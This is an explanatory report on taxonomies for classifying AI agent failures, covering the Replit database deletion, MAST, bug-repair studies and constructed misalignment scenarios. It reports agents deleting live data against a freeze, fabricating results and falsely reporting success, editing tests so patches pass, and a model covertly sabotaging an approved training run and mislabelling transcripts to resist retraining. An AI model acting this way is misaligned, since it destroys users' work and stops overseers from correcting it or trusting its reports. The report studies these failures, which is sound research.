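# Behavioural failure taxonomies in AI safety: finding causes and informing policy

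## What is a behavioural failure taxonomy?

A behavioural failure taxonomy is a set of named categories for the ways an AI system goes wrong, with a definition of each category and rules for assigning it. A failure is an event in which an AI system does something its users, its developers or the public did not want. The categories describe what the system did, for example deleting files outside its task or reporting success on work it never finished. They do not cover the subject of the task, the amount of damage or the cause of the failure. Many papers call the categories "failure modes", a term from engineering.

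### One deletion, five descriptions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people building software businesses, spent more than a hundred hours making an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs code from plain-language requests. Lemkin had declared a freeze, under which the agent was to change nothing without permission. The agent nevertheless ran commands that wiped the app's live database, which by SaaStr's count held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, dates the deletion to 18 July in *Incident 1152*.

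The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved version, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The same article reports that before the deletion, the agent had been producing fake data, fake reports and false test results, which Lemkin took for attempts to cover up bugs. Most of what the public knows about the session comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent deleted data from the production database (Fortune, 2025).

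There are at least five ways to write this event down.

| Description | Question it answers | Entry for the Replit event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark result | Did the system pass the test? | One fail, if a test had posed the same job |
| Policy label | Which subject or rule does the failure concern? | Privacy and data governance, among others |
| Harm category | What damage followed? | Economic and reputational |
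| Failure category | What did the system do? | Destructive action during a freeze; false report about recovery |
| Candidate causes | Which conditions produced it? | Shared database, unenforceable freeze, missing documentation |

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Suppose one of its 100 tasks gives an agent access to a live database and asks it to find out why a query returns nothing, without changing anything. An agent that wipes the database loses one point, and so does an agent that changes nothing but fails to find the problem. If they get everything else right, both score 99, and a reader cannot tell from the score alone which one should be kept away from customer records.

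Policy labels name the subject or rule that a failure concerns, such as self-harm, weapons or privacy, regardless of what the system did. The closest thing to a policy label for this event is in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. It lists the principles at stake as accountability, privacy and data governance, robustness and digital security, safety, and transparency and explainability. That may be enough to send the case to the right office, but "privacy and data governance" would apply equally if the agent had emailed the records to a stranger instead of deleting them.

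The same entry lists the harm as economic or property damage and reputational damage, with businesses as the affected party. Harm depends heavily on what happens after the system acts. The entry's explanation refers to permanent data loss, which conflicts with Lemkin's account of a successful rollback. If the rollback had been impossible, the same behaviour by the agent would have caused much worse harm.

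The failure category depends on the acts themselves, and this incident involved several: a destructive command against a standing instruction, a false statement about recovery and, earlier, fabricated data. Taxonomies classify these acts differently. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 incidents, classifies the deletion as "insufficient control", meaning that the user could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent. An automatic classifier at the AI Incident Database assigned the label "lack of capability or robustness", which is closer to a guess at the cause and is broad enough to also cover a chatbot's arithmetic errors.

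Accounts of the event mix up what the agent did with what caused it. SaaStr published a list of five "issues". Two of them, the broken freeze and the false statements about rollback, are things the agent did. The other three are conditions around it: development work and live data shared one database, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, and the platform had no mode for planning without risking the code. The entry on the broken freeze also includes a condition, because SaaStr wrote there that Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible to enforce.

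A root cause is a condition whose removal would have prevented the failure and would prevent similar ones. A contributing factor made the failure more likely or worse but was not sufficient to cause it. The shared database is a good candidate for the root cause of the deletion, since an agent confined to a separate development database cannot delete live data, however badly it follows instructions. Replit later separated the databases, and according to its later documentation, development changes no longer directly modify live data.

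But a separate database would not prevent the false statement about rollback. The missing documentation looks more relevant to that failure, and Masad offered it as an explanation, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covers database changes, so either the information did not reach the agent or the agent did not use it. The session therefore contained at least two failures that probably need different fixes.

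The agent also offered its own explanation, that it had "panicked" when queries came back empty. This deserves little weight because it is generated text of the same kind as the confident, false account of the backups that the agent gave in the same session.

### From fault to failure

Engineers separated causes from behaviour long before there were AI agents. Dependable computing is the study of when people can justifiably trust a computer system to do its job. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, set out a chain of three terms:

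- A **fault** is the judged or supposed cause of an error.
- An **error** is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A **failure** is the event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service.

A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it. The error it produces may spread from one component to the next or disappear harmlessly, for instance when the program overwrites the bad value. Many errors never reach the boundary where users receive the service, and a failure occurs only when one does.

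In the Replit case, the fault might be the agent's access to live data, which lay dormant through days of ordinary work. The error would be the wrong state the system briefly entered after queries came back empty. The public accounts do not establish what that state was, but the agent's working context may have contained text that treated the database as broken. The failure was the destructive command that followed.

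A behavioural category describes the failure at the end of the chain. It names how the system departed from correct service, which Avižienis and colleagues call a failure mode. What counts as the failure depends on where the investigator draws the boundary of the system, because the failure of one component is a fault for whatever relies on it. If the system is the agent, the deletion is the failure, but if the system is SaaStr's app, the deletion is a fault and the failure is that users of the app find no data. An investigator may therefore need to explain a "destructive action" in one investigation and cite it as part of the explanation in another.

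Avižienis and colleagues note that system failures often turn out, on later examination, to come from several faults that existed at the same time. A failure's category may therefore not be enough to identify a single cause.

They also classify failure modes from four viewpoints: what was wrong with the service (its content, its timing or both), whether the system signalled the problem, whether all users saw the same thing, and how bad the consequences were. Later sections call each viewpoint an axis, meaning one independent question on which to classify every failure. The signalling axis covers the agent's statement about rollback, which the label "destructive action" leaves out. In their terms, the statement resembles a false alarm, a report that a function is gone when it still works. In this report's terms, the consequences axis belongs with harm categories.

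That work also notes that failures can be "subjective and disputable", because a system can meet its written specification and still deliver something its users find unacceptable. Two honest people may therefore disagree about whether a failure occurred, even before they try to classify it.

### Where the practice comes from

Listing failure modes goes back at least to 1949, when US military procedures described failure mode and effects analysis. An analyst lists the ways each part of a design could fail and works out how each failure would affect the rest of the system. IEEE's *Failure Mode* gives the example of a capacitor, which can fail open, fail short or drift from its proper value, and each failure affects the circuit differently. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) replaced a 1974 standard for ships and applied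 to the whole department. Criticality analysis ranks the failure modes, and many versions of the method do this by multiplying scores for severity, probability and difficulty of detection.

A typical worksheet has separate columns for the failure mode, its possible causes and its effects, much like the table above. Engineers can list failure modes before anything breaks because they know what the parts are and how such parts have failed before. But nobody has a comparable parts list for the inside of a large language model, so builders of AI taxonomies draw theirs much more from failures that have already happened.

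Another model comes from the psychologist James Reason, who distinguished slips, lapses and mistakes in *Human Error* (1990). A slip is an error in carrying out a sound plan, such as pressing the button next to the right one. A lapse is a forgotten step. A mistake is a plan that was wrong to begin with. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Moving the buttons apart helps prevent slips but doesn't help an operator who has misunderstood the situation.

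But applying Reason's scheme requires knowing what the person intended. The Replit deletion would resemble a lapse if the freeze instruction had dropped out of the text the model was working from, or a mistake if the agent had assumed the database was already empty and not worth protecting. The command could be identical in both cases, so a purely behavioural category gives them the same name. This makes the category easier to assign but less informative about the remedy.

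Early lists of AI failures came mostly from thinking about what could go wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an imagined cleaning robot to illustrate five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (scoring well on the objective in a way its designer did not intend), oversight that is impractical to apply often, unsafe exploration during learning, and bad behaviour when conditions differ from those in training. It groups these by source, which may be a wrong objective, a right objective that the designer cannot check often enough, or a learning process that goes badly. The list therefore mixes behaviours and causes, and the evidence for it was mainly argument and small experiments.

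### Traces, raters and agreement

The rater is the person or model that assigns the categories. Ideally, the rater reads the trace, which is the record of an AI system's inputs, written reasoning, actions and outputs during a run. Outsiders often don't have access to the trace. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor works from news articles, and a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, generates its harm types, severity ratings and lists of affected parties. A model that rates incidents from news articles inherits any errors in the reporting and can add its own.

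A single-label rule gives each failure one category, while a multi-label rule allows several. The OECD's monitor uses both. It classifies each event as either an incident or a hazard (something that could have led to harm), using the most common classification when the articles about the event are classified differently. It allows several harm types per event, which is why the Replit entry has two. If failure categories were single-label, a rater would have to choose between the deletion and the false statement about rollback, and the statistics would leave out the other. A multi-label rule would keep both, but the category totals would then add up to more than the number of events.

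If two raters read the same traces and assign different categories, the counts depend on who did the reading. The usual check is kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of cases to which the raters gave the same label. Chance agreement is the share they would label the same if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

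The correction for chance can be large. Suppose two raters mark 100 traces for "false report", each says yes to 30, and they agree on 20 of the yeses and 60 of the noes. Observed agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58, so kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. For a rarer category, suppose each rater says yes to 5 traces, with only one in common. They agree on 92 of the 100 traces, but chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is only about 0.16. In 91 of those 92 cases, they agree that the failure is absent. Serious failures are often rare, so 92% agreement on one of them can be very weak evidence that raters identify it consistently. Even a high kappa doesn't show that the labels are correct, because two raters with the same misconception can agree perfectly.

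### Two claims to test

The case for behavioural taxonomies rests on two claims: that they help investigators find causes, and that they help inform policy.

In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a code editor, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Judged by behaviour alone, this case belongs with the Replit one. If the category helps investigators find causes, grouping the two cases should suggest a condition they share, such as a coding agent with the power to delete live data, and removing that condition should prevent more deletions of the same kind. The grouping could also mislead investigators. The OECD's entry attributes the PocketOS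 deletion to the agent misreading a routine task, whereas Replit's agent acted against an explicit order to leave everything alone. Making agents better at obeying such orders might therefore not have prevented the PocketOS deletion.

The claim that a taxonomy informs policy needs different evidence. An official who reads "economic harm" learns that a business lost something. To decide whether agents should need human approval before deleting live data, the official has to know that the agents deleted data, and how often. A behavioural category can provide that information if raters apply it consistently, but it informs policy only if officials make different decisions because of it.

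## How are failure categories found and tested?

Researchers find failure categories in three main ways. They read the traces of systems that failed, they ask experts which failures to expect, or they construct situations that might tempt a system to misbehave and see what it does. Reading traces has the best-documented procedure, and the usual example is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*

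In a multi-agent system, several language-model agents with different roles exchange messages to finish a task. In ChatDev, one of the seven systems in the study, the agents act as the staff of a small software company. Some design a program, others write it and others check it.

### From traces to categories

Researchers first choose which traces to read. Cemri and colleagues picked five systems that differed in purpose and organisation, ran them on ordinary benchmark tasks rather than specially difficult ones, and collected more than 30 traces from each. They held back two more systems for a later test. The study's traces average over 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent more than 20 hours reading them.

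The annotators described what went wrong in their own words, without a list to choose from. Social scientists call this open coding. It is part of grounded theory, a method from the 1960s in which researchers derive categories from their material instead of testing ones they fixed in advance. The annotators compared each new description with the existing ones and kept reading until they found nothing new in further traces, a point grounded theorists call saturation. Then they grouped related descriptions into categories and wrote a definition for each.

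Three annotators separately applied this first draft to five traces, and their kappa was 0.24, which is poor agreement, especially among members of the same project. They went through their disagreements, rewrote definitions, and split, merged, added or dropped categories. Kappa rose to 0.92 on five new traces and was 0.84 on another five. Testing on new traces matters because raters who have just argued about a trace tend to agree on it afterwards, even if the definitions are still vague.

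The result was 14 categories in three groups. The shares below come from the version of April 2025, which covers just over 200 traces.

| Category | What happens | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Specification issues** | | **41.77%** |
| Disobey task specification | Agents ignore a requirement of the task | 10.98% |
| Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 0.50% |
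| Step repetition | Agents redo finished steps | 17.14% |
| Loss of conversation history | Agents lose earlier context | 3.33% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise that they should stop | 9.82% |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | | **36.94%** |
| Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts without reason | 2.33% |
| Fail to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on a wrong assumption | 11.65% |
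| Task derailment | Agents drift from the task | 7.15% |
| Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something important | 1.66% |
| Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another sent | 0.17% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.98% |
| **Task verification** | | **21.30%** |
| Premature termination | Agents stop before the work is done | 7.82% |
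| No or incomplete verification | Agents skip checks or check too little | 6.82% |
| Incorrect verification | Agents check the work and get the check wrong | 6.66% |

The percentages are shares of all recorded failures, so they add up to 100. About one failure in six was a repeated step, but the share of runs with a repeated step may differ because a single run can contribute several failures.

### Three categories in their traces

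In one example of disobeying a task specification, a user asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, and its agents produced a program that drew on a small fixed list of words. The prompt may have been too vague, so Cemri and colleagues wrote a more explicit one that ruled out a fixed word bank and asked for a new random word each day. ChatDev still used a fixed list, and the program had new errors as well.

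In another task, ChatDev wrote a chess program that passed every round of review but accepted illegal moves. The reviewing agents had checked things like whether the code compiled and had comments, but they hadn't tested it against the rules of chess. This is incomplete verification, because the checks took place but could not have caught the illegal moves.

The example of information withholding comes from AppWorld, where a supervisor agent directs other agents that each operate one app. The supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read in the app's documentation that the username was the account's phone number, but did not tell the supervisor. It tried the email address, reported that the credentials were wrong and asked for the correct ones. The logins kept failing until the task failed.

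The supervisor also never asked what form the username should take, so a rater could record a failure to ask for clarification in the same trace. "Withholding" is a loaded name because it implies that the agent knew the detail was important, while the trace shows only that its message left the detail out. Cemri and colleagues point out that missing information can also result from a long context or lost history.

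Cemri and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as evidence that many of the failures come from how people organise these systems, not only from the underlying model. They tested two changes to ChatDev with the same model. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and an extra check against the high-level aims of the task raised it by 15.6. These gains support their interpretation for ChatDev, although most of the failures remained.

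### How much the agreement figures can bear

The headline kappa for MAST, 0.88, is the average of the second and third rounds, so it is based on ten traces. With 14 categories, ten traces give each pair of raters 140 yes-or-no decisions, which is reasonable for the taxonomy as a whole but leaves only ten for each category. The ten traces may well include no case of an agent ignoring another's input, for example, so agreement on that category is close to untested.

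The two systems held back from the start provide a better test. Cemri and colleagues applied the finished categories to these systems, OpenManus and Magentic-One, on benchmarks they had not used during development, and got a kappa of 0.79 without changing any definitions. Annotators from outside the project might agree less often, because the people who wrote the definitions also remember the discussions behind them.

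Most of the labels come from OpenAI's o1. Cemri and colleagues gave it the definitions and compared its labels with those of the human raters on the third-round traces. Its agreement with the raters (kappa) was 0.58 with definitions alone and 0.77 with worked examples added. With the examples, it found 77% of the failures the raters had found, and the raters had also reported about 83% of the failures it reported. It then labelled the rest of the collection, so the table above may leave out failures that o1 tends to miss.

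The shares also depend on which traces are included. By the final version of October 2025, the collection had grown to 1,642 traces, the share for failing to ask for clarification had fallen from 11.65% to 6.8%, and the share for incorrect verification had risen from 6.66% to 9.1%. Both sets of figures may be correct. Researchers chose the systems for variety rather than sampling from the multi-agent systems people actually use, and a different mix could easily change the shares again. It is therefore safer to use MAST to rank the most common failures in one system on one set of tasks than to make claims about multi-agent systems in general.

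### Marking the decisive step

A label on a whole trace doesn't show where the failure happened. Two raters can both write "task derailment" but mean different moments, and this will count as agreement when kappa is calculated.

*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three tools that repair bugs in existing software. All three ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and were tested on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from Python projects. Two of the tools were agents that explore the code freely, and the third, Agentless, follows a fixed sequence of stages. Raters marked the step at which the decisive failure emerged.

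Two annotators drafted nine categories from 50 traces of OpenHands, one of the three agents. Four annotators then worked through 150 failed cases from all three agents, with two people on each case. They could assign several categories and also wrote down the causes and effects they saw. If a failure didn't fit anything on the list, an annotator could propose a change, which all four reviewed. The 150 cases required no further categories. The final taxonomy has 25 subcategories under the nine categories, and the annotators recorded 342 failures.

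Kappa ranged from 0.72 to 0.77 for both the category and the decisive step, though the kappa for the step covers only the two agents because Agentless has no comparable steps. These values are lower than MAST's 0.88, but they come from a much larger set of cases and a harder task, so they are probably stronger evidence that trained people can apply such categories consistently.

Some of the subcategories describe behaviour precisely. "Validation retreat" covers cases where a tool changes the test instead of the code. In one case, a tool's first patch to the web framework Django failed its tests, and the tool then edited the test script on the grounds that this would "better match real Django usage". "Evasive repair" means hiding a bug's symptom, such as by making the program ignore the error. But the same list includes "insufficient domain knowledge", which is a cause that a rater has to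 infer from a wrong patch.

Liu and colleagues provide better evidence about frequency than the MAST study does, because they drew their 150 cases at random from the 329 bug reports that at least one tool had failed to fix. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about six percentage points, though they state five. Of Agentless's failed cases, 51.3% included a failure to find the right place in the code. About half of the two agents' failed cases included a failure in the later loop of testing and revising. These estimates cover only three tools, one model and one benchmark. Saturation has the same limits, since finding no new category in 150 cases is good evidence about Python bug reports but weak evidence about anything else.

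### Letting a model write the labels

The main annotation in the bug-repair study took about 620 person-hours, or roughly four hours per case. Few developers will do that much work each time they change a system, which makes it tempting to have a model write the free-form descriptions and software group them.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reviews a competition in which teams improved agents that help to maintain industrial equipment such as chillers. The organisers had model-written failure labels for the agents' runs, and the retrospective merges labels with related meanings into a smaller hierarchy. A model can describe one behaviour in many ways, so there can be more labels than distinct failures.

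Deciding how far to merge labels takes judgement, even with software. In the same retrospective, Patel and colleagues grouped the competitors' code by strategy. They converted each submission into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts near each other, and looked for clusters. Code for executing plans fell into three tight clusters with only 1.6% left over, while code for making plans fell into seven loose ones with 32% left over. When they sorted the planning code into five groups and repeated the work with a different embedding model, two of the five did not hold up. Clusters of failure labels could be just as fragile, so anyone who builds categories this way should at least change the embedding model, see which groups remain, and apply those to fresh traces, as they would with categories of their own.

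Across the competition's 22 scenarios, the rate of hallucination (made-up content) had a correlation of about −0.93 with overall task quality. Patel and colleagues treat this rate as a leading indicator of wider failure. The correlation also bears on which labels are worth having, because a scenario's hallucination rate added little information beyond its quality score.

### Failures that experts forecast

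Experts can list possible failures before any trace exists. The engineers' worksheets and the imagined cleaning robot in the previous section are examples of this approach, and Microsoft's taxonomy of failures in AI agents also relies partly on expert judgement. The advantage is that the list can include failures that nobody has seen yet, including those it would be irresponsible to wait for.

A list of failures forecast by experts doesn't include a count of total cases, so it can't show how often each failure occurs. An expert can rate a failure as likely, but that is an opinion until someone counts cases. Experts also make forecasts without applying the categories to traces, which is the step that exposed the problems in MAST's first draft. Two experts may both endorse a category called "loss of control" and not realize they would apply it differently until they have a trace to label.

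### Failures that researchers construct

A constructed case study lies between forecasting and observation. Researchers imagine a failure, build a simulated workplace in which it could happen, and run real models in it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describe four failure modes that they found this way:

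- **Covert sabotage:** a model secretly changes the work instead of refusing it.
- **Assisting fraud:** a model helps a user to hide financial misconduct.
- **Motivated mislabelling:** a model that grades other models gives a label it knows to be wrong, because it objects to how people will use the label.
- **Coaching whistleblowers:** a model steers a human towards disclosing confidential information.

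Two failure categories are harmful compliance, where the model follows a harmful request, and agentic misalignment, where it pursues an aim of its own against instructions. A fraud scenario produced both. In some runs, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide from investors a $35,000 payment he had made to himself. In another, it used the founder's laptop to warn the investors after he had told it to stop.

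In the sabotage scenario, a model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected, on welfare grounds, to a training run that its managers have approved. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times per model and used GPT-5.5 to classify the outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 runs and concealed the interference in 11 of them. In one of those 11, it replaced a key input file with zeros, so that the training appeared to succeed but changed nothing. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never did so in their 200 combined runs, although most sometimes intervened and told the team.

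At least one current model will repeatedly carry out covert sabotage in a particular situation, but these runs cannot show how often this happens in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined this one mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody found the version in which it would fail. Even zero cases in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16% in the same scenario. Gemini's output also included a remark that the situation might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs. The earlier study in this line, Anthropic's 2025 *agentic misalignment* work, shaped the result more, because the researchers deliberately removed the ethical ways for a model to reach its goal.

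Motivated mislabelling matters more directly for taxonomies because models now do much of the rating. Lynch and colleagues had models judge transcripts in which Claude had refused an operator's instruction for ethical reasons. The models only had to judge whether Claude had followed the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls when told that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train such refusals out of future models, and in 16.7% when told this about the "compliant" label instead. Models from other companies erred much less often, in 1.1% to 14.4% of calls under the first prompt, but the transcripts concerned values that Claude models are especially likely to defend.

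Stricter definitions worked for MAST's human raters. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" also cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, but the model then returned no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused to choose one. A kappa measured on harmless traces may therefore overstate how well a model rates traces where it effectively favours one side. Researchers who use model raters for safety failures should check them against human raters on those traces.

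### Is MAST a good taxonomy?

In *A Method for Taxonomy Development and Its Application in Information Systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) proposed that a useful taxonomy is concise, robust (it separates things that differ), comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. Many later taxonomy builders have adopted these five criteria. The paper also defines a taxonomy strictly, as a set of dimensions where every object has exactly one value on each dimension.

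A single run can involve both step repetition and incorrect verification, so MAST's 14 categories are not mutually exclusive. MAST meets the strict definition only in a formal sense, if we treat each category as a separate yes-or-no dimension, as the raters did.

It does well on conciseness. Fourteen categories fit on a page, and raters can keep them in mind while reading a very long trace.

The taxonomy's robustness is more doubtful. The three groups are only weakly correlated (0.17 to 0.32), but some pairs of individual categories reach 0.63, and Cemri and colleagues warn that an automatic rater might confuse categories with similar symptoms. The categories also sort failures by behaviour, such as "step repetition", while the groups sort them by presumed origin, such as "specification issues". If a checking agent misses an early error, Cemri and colleagues want the rater to record that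 error as well as the failed check. This is sensible for debugging, but it requires the rater to trace the cause before choosing a label.

Cemri and colleagues do not claim that MAST is comprehensive. They deliberately left out inefficiency, for example, to concentrate on correctness, so MAST has no category for an AppWorld run in which two agents took ten rounds of conversation to fetch ten songs that a single request could have returned. Other gaps appeared when people applied MAST to new systems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers agents that jointly forecast prediction markets, and in one of its three cases the agents anchored on a midpoint between their estimates. The paper finds no clean match in MAST and settles on category 2.4, which it describes as agents holding different interpretations of the same target, but MAST defines 2.4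 as information withholding. If studies cite a category's number without its definition, they can use the same number for different failures.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) is the best test so far of how well MAST can be extended. It studies agents that belong to different parties, each with its own private context. Its taxonomy includes failures that MAST lacks, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed capability. These are easy to add because MAST is close to a flat list. But three MAST categories, lost history, conversation reset and step repetition, do not arise in this setting, and step repetition was the most common failure in the April 2025 figures. An extended MAST would need to state which kinds of system each category applies to.

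According to Nickerson and colleagues, an explanatory taxonomy gives its users useful information about an object without describing it in full. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) offers partial evidence on whether MAST does this, comparing failed and successful runs by three models. Incorrect verification was the failure that best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones for Gemini 3 Flash, and in 83% and 43% for Kimi K2. For GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones, so a developer could not have told from the label alone whether one of that model's runs had succeeded.

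## What do failure categories show that a benchmark score does not?

Suppose two agents each fail 30 of 100 tasks on the same benchmark. Agent A stops early on 24 of those 30 and falsely reports success on the other 6. Agent B stops early on 6 and falsely reports success on 24. Both score 70%, so a buyer who sees only the scores has no reason to prefer either one.

Most buyers should prefer agent A, because when an agent stops early, the user can usually see that the work is unfinished and run it again. When an agent falsely reports success, the user may deploy a broken program and find out weeks later. The agents also need different repairs. Agent A might need a higher step limit or a clearer statement of when a task is done. Neither would do much to fix agent B, which needs something like an independent check of its reports against the files. If the buyer already runs such a check on everything,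 agent B's false reports do little more harm than agent A's early stops. The buyer therefore needs the category counts to compare the risks, but the counts alone aren't enough.

### Categories from a system's own traces

MAST applies the same 14 categories to every multi-agent system. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaMAST, a procedure in which language models read the traces of one system and write a taxonomy for it, without any person writing categories or labelling traces. Some of the same researchers developed MAST.

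The models start by describing the subject matter, the agents' roles, and recurring signals such as loops, cut-off answers and tool errors. They then propose categories in three groups, based on where the fix would go. A developer would fix system-level failures in the software around the agents, role-specific failures by changing one agent's job, and domain-specific failures by adding knowledge of the subject. Placing a category therefore requires guessing the fix first. Finally, the models remove duplicates and any category without evidence in the traces. Over 203 uses of the procedure, the median list shrank from 24 categories to 20.

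The draft taxonomy must then pass an agreement test. Four language models label the same five traces, held back for this test. They first agree on which errors occurred, then classify them. The taxonomy passes if the average kappa between pairs of models is at least 0.75. If not, the models merge, add or relabel categories and try again, for up to five rounds.

This test is fairly lenient. The kappa measures agreement on broad areas of failure instead of individual categories, and settling the errors jointly probably removes much of the disagreement about whether anything went wrong. A taxonomy may also pass partly by luck, since it gets up to five attempts on five traces each. Cemri and colleagues say that the test shows consistent use, not correctness.

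The derived taxonomies differ a lot. Across six domains, pairs of taxonomies shared on average only 14% of their combined categories. For example, the taxonomy for science questions includes violations of physical laws, and the one for a simulated marketplace includes failures to use bargaining leverage. A general list like MAST could hardly include failures this specific. The overlap rose to 50% when the researchers mapped the categories onto a fixed set of broad failures, such as looping and format violations.

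### One task behind a two-point gap

Cemri and colleagues tested whether such categories help an agent by giving SWE-agent, a tool that repairs software bugs, 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified Mini. They compared four versions of the agent, all using GPT-5. In three of them, the agent paused to review its own work after exploring the code, after its first edits and before submitting. These three differed only in what guided the review.

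| Guide for the review | Tasks solved | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 25 of 50 | 50% |
| Free-text criticism | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| MAST's 14 categories | 34 of 50 | 68% |
| Categories derived by AdaMAST | 35 of 50 | 70% |

The derived categories' two-point advantage over MAST comes from one task in one run of each version, so it is no evidence of a difference. The comparison also favoured the derived categories, because AdaMAST drew them from SWE-agent's attempts at the same benchmark.

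Even the larger gaps are uncertain. With 50 tasks per version, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 19 percentage points for the difference between two versions. The 20-point gap between no review and derived categories barely exceeds that margin, and the 8-point gap between free text and MAST is well within it. Comparing the versions task by task could narrow the margin, since all four were given the same tasks.

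A second experiment used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran the 50 tasks three times. The agent solved 96 of 150 without a taxonomy, 101 with MAST and 106 with derived categories. With derived categories, it solved five more tasks than without a taxonomy in one run, four more in another and one more in the third. Because the difference varied this much, a single run of 50 tasks can establish little.

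The best evidence for derived categories comes from a larger test on mathematics. The researchers had software redesign a multi-agent system step by step, using feedback on its failures, and then tested the result on 655 problems not used in the redesign. The final system solved 576 with free-text feedback, 586 with MAST and 602 with derived categories. Sampling error doesn't easily explain the 26-problem gap between derived categories and free-text feedback. But each figure comes from a single redesign, and repeating it with the same kind of feedback might have produced a different score.

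It's also unclear how much the categories contribute. In a smaller test on 30 theorem-based maths questions, Cemri and colleagues presented the same diagnosis either as categories or as ordinary prose. Average accuracy over three runs was 56.7% with categories and 61.1% with prose, a difference within the noise. They conclude that the benefit comes from working out a vocabulary once and reusing it, not from the format. A developer examining one system at one time may therefore lose nothing by reading a good written diagnosis without the labels.

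### Failures in runs that pass

The Claude Code experiment shows more clearly why categories are useful. GPT-5 labelled the 150 sessions from one repeat (50 for each of the three versions) using a taxonomy of 32 categories. In 61 sessions, it found that the agent had run only some of the tests but reported overall success. Of those 61, 36 passed the benchmark.

More than a third of the 99 passing sessions contained a false or overstated report. They passed because the benchmark runs its own tests on the finished code, and the code was correct. A user without those tests would have had to rely on the agent's report, in which the agent claimed more than it had checked. This is agent B's failure, and the score does not reflect it in these runs.

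The same labels show why a developer shouldn't choose categories by how well they predict the score. Sessions with a misreported test run failed 41% of the time, not much above the 34% for all sessions. The agent changed files unrelated to the bug in 12 sessions, and 11 of those failed. A developer who kept only the predictive categories would keep unrelated changes and drop false reports, even though false reports matter most in ordinary work, where no benchmark checks what the agent did.

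Categories can also show what an improvement consists of. SWE-agent solved ten more tasks with derived categories than with no review, but not every kind of failure became less common. Runs whose main failure was a patch with unwanted contents fell from 13 to 0, while those whose main failure was superficial testing rose from 12 to 14. The agent seems to have learned to tidy its patches within each run, but not to test them properly.

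More labels do not always mean more information. Of 223 traces from the bug-fixing experiments, 89% had a combination of categories that no other trace shared, whereas a pass-or-fail score sorts traces into only two groups. But a careless rater would also produce many unique combinations. Labels can also make a reader's judgement worse. When the researchers asked models to predict whether a run had succeeded, accuracy on the theorem questions fell by 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the models first had to check the run against every category. The models found real problems in the run and wrongly concluded that the whole run had failed.

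### How well the labels match expert judgement

These uses depend on labels that people would recognise as correct. Cemri and colleagues tested this on TRAIL, a set of 117 agent traces that four software engineers had labelled with 20 hand-written categories. A panel of four language models labelled the traces with TRAIL's categories and, separately, with 29 categories that AdaMAST derived. Agreement between the panel and the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.516 with TRAIL's categories and 0.682 with the derived ones.

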